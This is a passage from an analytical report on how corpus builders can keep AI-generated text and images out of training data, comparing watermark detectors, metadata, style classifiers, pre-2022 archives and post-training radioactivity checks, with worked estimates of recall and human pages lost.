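The choice between the 10% and 33% estimates for English pages therefore matters far more than whether a company filters for its own marks.

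The results also depend on who posts the text. The survival rate would be higher than 60% if most people paste a chatbot's answers unchanged, and lower if the operators of bulk content sites rewrite everything.

### How much human text the filter loses

Checking for every company's watermark means running every company's detector. The detectors use different keys, so their mistakes on a human page should be nearly independent. If each of *k* detectors wrongly flags a share *f* of unmarked pages, together they flag

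1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If five detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human pages, and their errors are independent, a filter that removes any page flagged by at least one of them would remove 4.9% of human pages. A crawl with 7 billion human pages would lose about 343 million of them. In the hopeful case, the synthetic share of the remaining pages would rise from 16.0% to 16.5%, because the filter removes more human pages.

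The operator can choose a lower false positive rate because the score of unmarked text follows a known distribution. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* gives the formula for a SynthID-Text score based on *n* tokens and *m* tournament rounds per token:

*z* = (mean score − 1/2) / √(1/(4*mn*))

In human text, each of the *mn* numbers is like a fair coin toss, so *z* is usually close to zero. A threshold of 2.88 flags one unmarked page in 500, and a threshold of 3.54 flags one in 5,000. A higher threshold also misses more marked text.

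The next table assumes that 70% of synthetic text has a watermark, that every passage is 200 tokens long and that nobody has edited it. It starts from OpenAI's result for textGrain, about 80% detection at a 1% false positive rate, and assumes bell-curve scores:

| False positive rate of each of five detectors | Human pages lost | Marks detected | Synthetic share left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4.9% | 80% | 16.5% |
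| 0.2% | 1.0% | 61% | 19.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 53% | 21.3% |
| 0.02% | 0.1% | 35% | 24.4% |

Cutting the loss of human pages from 343 million to 7 million would therefore give up more than half of the filter's benefit. The tradeoff is smaller for longer pages. At 400 tokens, where OpenAI detected about 95% of marks, the strictest setting in the table would still detect 67%.

Style-based detectors have the same tradeoff. He and Govindan cite tests in which lowering Binoculars' false positive rate from 5% to 1% raised the share of AI texts it missed from 20% to 27% on one benchmark and from 33% to 42% on another.

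The right detection threshold depends on what share of the corpus is marked. Suppose Anthropic filtered a crawl of 10 billion pages, one in 1,000 of which had Claude's watermark. A detector that caught every marked page would remove 10 million, but with a 1% false positive rate it would also remove about 100 million unmarked pages, so only one discarded page in 11 would be marked. The false positive rate would have to be below about 0.1% for most of the discarded pages to be marked.

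The real error rates for detecting Claude's marks are unknown outside Anthropic. The Next Web (2026) reported in August that the company had published no figures for false positives or missed marks.

Real web pages can also break the coin-toss assumption. Suppose a page repeats one sentence 50 times. The key gives each copy nearly the same numbers, so the repeats add almost no evidence, but a detector that counts them all treats them as 50 independent sentences. If the sentence has an excess by chance, the repeats raise *z* about sevenfold. A detector can avoid this by counting each distinct sequence of words once.

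Repetition across pages is harder to fix. If a standard legal notice happens to score above the threshold, the filter will drop every page that consists mostly of that notice. The average loss may still be 1%, but it would be concentrated in a few kinds of page. Deduplication would remove many of these pages anyway.

### Human writing with a genuine mark

A filter also removes human work that has a genuine watermark, such as an essay that Claude translated. Whether such pages count as losses depends on what the builder means by "synthetic". Suppose that, of 100 pages, a model wrote 30, a model translated 10 from human originals, and people wrote 60 without AI. A filter that catches 56% of both the generated and the translated pages, and removes none of the others, removes 16.8 generated pages and 5.6 translated ones and keeps 77.6 pages.

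| How the builder classes translations | Synthetic share before | Synthetic share after | Human pages lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | 40% | 22.7% | None |
| Human | 30% | 17.0% | 8% |

For the second builder, the 8% loss is larger than the 4.9% from five loosely set detectors, and a stricter threshold would reduce it but also catch less generated text. The share of translations on the web is a figure invented for this example. The real share is probably small for English and much larger for languages in which people publish little, so builders of multilingual corpora could lose the most.

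The same ambiguity affects the estimates of the synthetic web. Visokay and colleagues count AI-edited pages, and Dolezal and colleagues count "AI-assisted" ones. Some of these pages were only lightly edited by AI and contain too little of the model's wording for a detector to find a watermark. Even if every company marked all its output, a filter would miss some of the pages these estimates count.

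### Pictures

Nobody has measured what share of the images on the web is synthetic. Dolezal and colleagues say that comparable studies of other media are urgently needed. The calculations here assume 20%, a round number chosen only for illustration.

We can use the IPTC's Metawatch crawl to estimate a rough upper limit on recall for metadata without separate figures for coverage and survival. Only 0.22% of the crawled images had a C2PA manifest. If 20% of the images were synthetic, at most 0.22 / 20 = 1.1% of the synthetic ones had a manifest. Removing those would lower the synthetic share from 20% to 19.8%. If we counted only the images signed by OpenAI, recall would be 0.4%.

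The limit depends on the assumed share of synthetic images. Metawatch samples mostly news sites, which may use fewer generated pictures. If only 2% of their images were synthetic, up to 11% of those could have manifests. The count also leaves out pictures marked only with the unsigned IPTC field, such as those from Meta's generator, so a filter that read both manifests and that field would do somewhat better.

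A company that owns a social platform can read metadata in the original uploads. If 60% of the synthetic pictures people upload had metadata when they were made, and 70% of those still have it when they reach the platform, the filter's recall is 42%, and the synthetic share of the platform's pictures falls from 20% to 12.7%. This helps only with pictures on the company's own platform, because copies it crawls from other sites have already gone through other companies' software, which may have removed the metadata.

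Watermarks survive better, so access to detectors matters more. This calculation assumes that half of all synthetic pictures have SynthID and that 80% of these marks are still detectable. That rate is between the 98% measured for SynthID-O after combined changes in the laboratory and Ali's 65% on X, which probably understates survival. Google can check all of these marks. An independent builder can check OpenAI's pictures through OpenAI's API. The calculation assumes that these make up 30% of the marked pictures and that OpenAI allows enough requests. The false positive rate is 0.1%.

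| Builder and marks | Recall | Synthetic share left, from 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone, C2PA manifests in crawled copies | At most 1.1% | 19.8% |
| A platform's owner, metadata in its users' uploads | 42% | 12.7% |
| Google, SynthID | 40% | 13.1% |
| An independent builder, OpenAI's API | 12% | 18.0% |
| An independent builder without the API | About 1% | 19.8% |

Coverage is the main limit on Google's filter. The filter leaves 13.1%, and would leave 4.8% if every synthetic picture had SynthID, or 11.1% if coverage stayed the same but every mark survived. The independent builder would gain most from access to Google's detector, which would lower its figure to 13.1%, the same as Google's. Full coverage would lower it only to 16.0%, and perfect survival to 17.5%.

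The assumed 50% coverage is probably too high for an old image collection. OpenAI began adding SynthID only in spring 2026, so a collection from 2024 would contain mainly Google's marks. With 10% coverage, Google's filter would leave the collection 18.7% synthetic. The independent builder's filter would leave it close to the original 20%, because OpenAI's pictures from that time have no watermark.

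AI editing could also lower Google's recall. Suppose that people put half of the marked pictures through editors that add no readable mark, and that 20% of the marks survive in that half and 95% in the other. Overall survival then falls from 80% to 57.5% and recall falls to 29%, so 15.1% of the data left after filtering is synthetic. If those editors added SynthID instead, Google's recall would barely fall, but an independent builder could still read only the marks that OpenAI's tools had added.

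## What else can keep synthetic material out, and do marks add anything?

Corpus builders can also judge text by its style, use archives that predate chatbots, choose trusted sites or look for proof that a person made an item. On English text, the best style classifiers now catch far more synthetic material than marks do and rarely flag human work. At current prices, they cost too much to run on a whole web crawl, and free classifiers make many more mistakes. Marks can help builders who rely on free classifiers, and also allow a check on a finished model.

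### Classifiers that judge style

A style classifier needs no secret key. Developers usually train one on many human and AI texts, and it learns which phrasing is typical of each. Anthropic mentions two signs of AI text, the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and frequent use of the word "quietly".

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested the commercial classifier Pangram 4.1 and several general-purpose models on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. The general-purpose models had no special training for the task and read one document at a time to judge who had written it. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon both caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One member of the team works at Pangram. The team also left out doubtful human texts, so the test set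 was cleaner than a web crawl.

Pangram did about as well on human pages from the real web. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages that Common Crawl had saved before 2022, and it flagged two. At that rate, a filter would lose about 700,000 of 7 billion human pages. A single watermark detector with a 0.1% false positive rate would lose 7 million.

The free version, Open Pangram, did much worse on the old pages. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones (English and another language), although the team had set its threshold to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark. About a quarter of the web pages in the study are bilingual, so a filter based on Open Pangram would remove much human writing from multilingual sites. The errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates trigger them. Open Pangram also caught only 36% of AI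 texts in other languages, against 71% for Pangram 4.

A builder can reduce false positives by requiring two free classifiers to agree. Open Pangram and Binoculars jointly flagged only 0.3% of the 1.77 million old English-language pages. But each classifier alone caught about 72% of the AI texts in RAID, a public benchmark, and requiring both to flag a text would lower that to roughly 58%, allowing for the overlap in their misses.

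Two smaller studies also found that commercial classifiers make few errors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared four detectors, and only Pangram kept false positives to 0.5% or less without losing its ability to catch AI text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged none of 200 human texts and caught every text from recent models. With only 200 human texts, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

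Price is the main obstacle to filtering with detectors. Desai and colleagues put Pangram's standard price at $376 per 1,000 documents averaging 751 words, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 for the same number. Checking 10 billion such pages would cost about $3.8 billion with Pangram or $270 million with Sol, although a company running its own models would pay less than the list price. Visokay and colleagues checked only a small sample with Pangram 4 because of the cost. Open Pangram processed about 30 pages a second in their study, so 10 billion pages would take one machine about ten and a half years. A basic watermark check on 10 billion pages of 1,000 tokens would take about two years at the speed Meta measured.

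Style can also reveal which company's model wrote a text. In a test on stories, news articles and opinion pieces, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. A builder without Anthropic's key can therefore recognise much of Claude's writing. For the eight other companies, frontier models were right at most 35% of the time, and they usually mistook text from Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's.

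### Edited text and non-native writers

Classifiers react to a model's wording even when a person supplied the ideas. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of 642 published abstracts (*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, 2026). Pangram 3.2 flagged 64% of the improved abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Neither classifier flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013–2015.

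Karr and colleagues see a risk of unfair accusations against students. A corpus builder might not mind losing these texts, since a model chose many of the words. The abstracts were also only about 180 words long, so a watermark detector would have worked poorly on them.

After a commercial humanizer rewrote the AI versions, Pangram and GPTZero each caught fewer than 4% of them. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust against a different humanizer, so the result depends on the humanizer and the classifier version. Marks fail here too, because a full rewrite destroys a text watermark.

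Earlier research found that detectors often mistook non-native English for AI writing. At least one commercial detector now seems to avoid this. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's program. It flagged virtually none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT. They found no evidence of more false positives among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. GPTZero gave the team free access to its software.

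Free classifiers are far less consistent. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 of them on manuscripts that non-native authors had sent to a professional editing service, where one of the three researchers works. The dataset had 135,389 pairs of original and edited versions. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the false positive rate ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a method based on how highly a language model ranks each word. Human editing raised one detector's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. The study has no native-speaking authors for comparison, so it can't show whether the classifiers misjudge non-native writers more often than native ones.

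A watermark detector does not have this problem with unmarked text, because a human writer's words match the key only by chance, whatever the writer's style or fluency. Repeated passages are an exception because they distort the match.

### Using a classifier during repeated training

A classifier can prevent model collapse in small models even if it makes mistakes. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested this on GPT-2, an old OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, and SmolLM2, a family of small open models from Hugging Face. They cut Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-2 dataset into blocks of 512 tokens. A model fine-tuned on the human text read the first 256 tokens of each block and wrote the other 256. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these artificial blocks, had it write the next set,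 and continued for nine generations.

In the more realistic tests, the researchers mixed unlabelled human blocks into every generation's data and used a detector to estimate which blocks were synthetic. They based the detector on ModernBERT, a language model with 150 million parameters that is fast enough to check large amounts of text, and trained it on MAGE, a benchmark of about 450,000 human and AI texts. It correctly classified 95% of test texts from familiar sources and 86% when both the subject areas and the AI model were new to it.

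Drayson and colleagues did not delete the suspicious blocks. They drew a new training set at random from the mixture, giving each block *i* the weight

*w*ᵢ = (1 − *q*ᵢ)^*b* / Σⱼ (1 − *q*ⱼ)^*b*

Here *q* is the detector's estimate of the probability that a block is synthetic, and *b* controls how strongly the draw favours blocks that look human. For most of the models, the best value of *b* was 10. At that value, a block with *q* = 10% was about 357 times as likely to be drawn as one with *q* = 50%, though no block could enter the set more than ten times.

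The method nearly stopped the decline in one test, where about a third of the data was human and the rest came from the latest model and its predecessors. Without the detector, GPT-2's perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 29.2 to 31.3 over nine generations; with it, perplexity ended at 29.5. Across 12 combinations of model, sampling method and data mixture, final perplexity was 1.5% to 26% lower with the detector. Some measures of the generated text, such as variety, got worse in a few combinations.

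When half of the mixture was human, models trained this way did better than models trained on the human blocks alone, which is what a perfect filter would leave. Drayson and colleagues attribute the gain to the good synthetic blocks. But their method also drew one and a half times as many blocks as the mixture contained, or three times as many as a perfect filter would have left, so some of the gain may come from more training.

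The detector worked poorly on text from the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2, a model it hadn't been trained on. It was right 60% of the time with one sampling method and 40% with another, the latter worse than guessing. Drayson and colleagues had to train a new detector with additional data from RAID. A corpus builder would face this problem whenever a popular new model came out, and a crawl contains text from many models. A different classifier from the MAGE project also wrongly flagged 17% of the unedited manuscripts by non-native speakers in Park and colleagues' test.

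The published version, which Drayson and colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference, covers four models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. In every experiment they fine-tuned existing models on English Wikipedia articles, so the results are weak evidence about pretraining on the whole web.

### Old archives and trusted sites

The simplest filter is the date a page was collected. Common Crawl saved its older snapshots before many people used text generators, and nobody can add AI text to them now. Each snapshot that Visokay and colleagues studied contained between 1.1 and 2.1 billion pages with enough text to analyse. Models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 had written a little of the web before 2022, but Pangram flagged only two of 20,100 pages, which suggests that the amount was tiny.

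Filtering by date depends on the date of the snapshot, because a page in a new crawl can show any date. Even old web texts can be altered, and Desai and colleagues had to exclude some to which someone had later added AI summaries. They also found that dates inside a text can mislead a classifier. Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a mention of a date before 2022 as proof that a text was human. On AI-written texts based on a person's ideas, its accuracy was 80% overall but 35% when it gave this reason. Image datasets have a similar weakness, since an old list of addresses may now lead to new files. Comparing each file with its recorded hash would reveal the change.

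An old archive can also confirm that a person wrote the text in a new crawl. If a passage in a 2026 crawl already appears in a 2019 snapshot, a chatbot almost certainly didn't write it, even if the new copy is on a spam site. To use this check, a builder should keep the earliest copy of each document and its date, whereas the *Olmo 3* developers kept the latest copy.

A model trained only on pages archived before 2022 would know nothing of recent events, software or research. Old snapshots also contain machine translations, which some builders would want to remove. Mixing old and new pages is a compromise. If half of a corpus comes from before 2022 and half from an August 2026 crawl that is 24% synthetic, the corpus is about 12% synthetic.

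Choosing trusted sites achieves a similar reduction but discards much more text. The few hundred most heavily linked sites have 12% AI text but account for only 2.7% of the pages, so a builder who used only these would halve the synthetic share but lose 97% of the pages. The group also includes platforms such as WordPress.org, Wix and Yahoo. A builder could instead choose universities, courts and newspapers by name, but that would leave out most small businesses, local groups and personal sites, and the language people use there.

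### Proof that a person made something

Signed credentials can also identify human work. Camera makers use the same C2PA standard as AI companies, so a camera can sign a photograph when it takes it. A builder could then keep only pictures with a camera's signature. This filter would throw away real photographs that lack a signature, whereas a filter based on AI marks lets through synthetic pictures that lack a mark.

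Camera signatures would therefore have to be very common to be useful as an entry requirement. None of the 15 signed images in IPTC's Metawatch crawl had a camera maker's certificate, so a builder who required one would have kept nothing from that collection. Even an image with a camera signature may show synthetic material, as described earlier, because a camera can photograph a screen and a Nikon camera has signed an AI image.

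Text has no equivalent of a camera that signs photos as it takes them. A newspaper can sign an article to show that it published the words, but the signature can't show how the reporter wrote them. A watermark key can't show that a person wrote them either, because text without the mark may still be AI-generated.

### Checking a model after training

Watermarks, unlike the other methods, let a developer search a finished model's output for traces of marked data that slipped through the filter. This works because a model trained on marked output can learn the hidden pattern and reproduce it, a property researchers call radioactivity. Sablayrolles and colleagues introduced the idea in *Radioactive data* (2020), which marked the training images of image classifiers. In 2024 Sander and colleagues applied it to language models and showed that some watermarks persist in the output of a second model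 trained on marked text.

Suppose a key favours "grey" over "overcast" after certain words. A model trained on many marked passages containing those words may become slightly more likely to write "grey" after them. The trace should be fainter if the favoured word depends on a long window of preceding words, because each window then appears less often in the training data.

Kerner and colleagues tested whether models trained on marked pictures reproduce the mark. They made 1,000 pictures carrying BitMark, their watermark for the image generator Infinity, and fine-tuned two models on them. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector found the mark in 99.7% of new pictures from the fine-tuned model that was another copy of Infinity, and in 98.9% of those from the other, Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates images in a different way.

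This was an easy test because every fine-tuning picture had the mark, while only a small share of the pictures in a web crawl would carry any one mark. Kerner and colleagues also cite Dubiński and colleagues, who found that watermarks for diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion, left no such traces. Those models compress each training picture, add noise and learn to remove the noise, which can erase a faint mark. Kerner and colleagues think BitMark survives because it changes both the coarse shapes and the fine detail of a picture.

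*Watermark Degradation Across Model Iterations* (2026), from the same German research centre, CISPA, followed several image watermarks through repeated rounds of training and generation. One remained easy to detect in later generations even when only 1% of the training data had the mark. The others faded and eventually disappeared. The researchers combined the weak signals from many images in one statistical test rather than judging each image separately.

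Combining pictures helps because random variation averages out. If marked training data raises the average score of a model's pictures by ε standard deviations, the number of independent pictures needed for the expected result to reach a threshold of 3.09 is

*N* = (3.09 / ε)²

Detecting a shift of 0.1 takes about 950 pictures, and detecting a shift of 0.01 takes about 95,000. A developer can generate that many from its own model, so even a very weak trace could be measurable.

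A positive result would show that the corpus contains marked material but would not identify the marked items. Developers would want the result before paying for a full training run, so it makes sense to test a small trial model trained on a sample of the corpus. A negative result means little unless the watermark is known to leave traces, and even then it doesn't rule out unmarked synthetic data. Developers who deliberately train on their own model's output would have to generate it without the watermark, or the test would detect it too.

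Radioactivity could also help an ordinary filter. If someone fine-tunes an open model on a company's marked pictures and publishes the pictures it generates, the new pictures may carry the company's mark, which would let the company remove them from its next crawl.

### Combining marks with the other methods

Published practice does not yet include such a combination. The *Olmo 3* developers, for example, did not check for any marks. In explaining Claude's watermark, Anthropic gives compliance with the EU AI Act as the reason and does not mention training data.

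The next table estimates what marks would add for an English crawl that is 30% synthetic. It uses the two levels of mark-based recall from the previous section, 9% if a company reads only its own marks and 56% if all companies share their detectors, with a 1% false positive rate. It assumes that Open Pangram catches 72% of AI pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of human ones, and that the best commercial classifier catches 97% and wrongly flags 0.01%.

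| Style classifier | Synthetic share left without marks | With the company's own marks | With shared detectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.0% | 28.3% | 16.0% |
| Open Pangram | 11.2% | 10.4% | 5.3% |
| Best commercial classifier | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The real gains from marks would probably be smaller than the table shows. It assumes marks catch the same share of pages whether or not the classifier has missed them, but heavy rewriting defeats both marks and classifiers. The 97% also comes from benchmark texts, and a crawl contains more edited or disguised text.

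Marks remove little compared with the best commercial classifier, and a mark detector with a 1% false positive rate would discard 100 times as many human pages. A builder who has that classifier should set a much stricter threshold for marks. A watermark detector's low false positive rate is more valuable to a builder who can afford only free classifiers. Open Pangram would discard about 315 million of 7 billion human pages, while a watermark detector set to a 0.1% false positive rate would discard 7 million. This builder could drop marked pages and give the others a lower weight according to their style, as Drayson and colleagues did, so that a classifier mistake would not remove a page.

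Marks could also improve the classifiers. Some of the benchmarks that Visokay and colleagues used to measure missed AI texts contain only output from 2023 models. A company that finds its own watermark in a new crawl can collect real pages that its current models helped to write. It could use them to measure how many a style classifier misses and to retrain the classifier when a new model appears. The retrained classifier might then recognise text from the same models that has lost its mark. The collection would not be fully representative, because it would leave out the pages people had edited most heavily.
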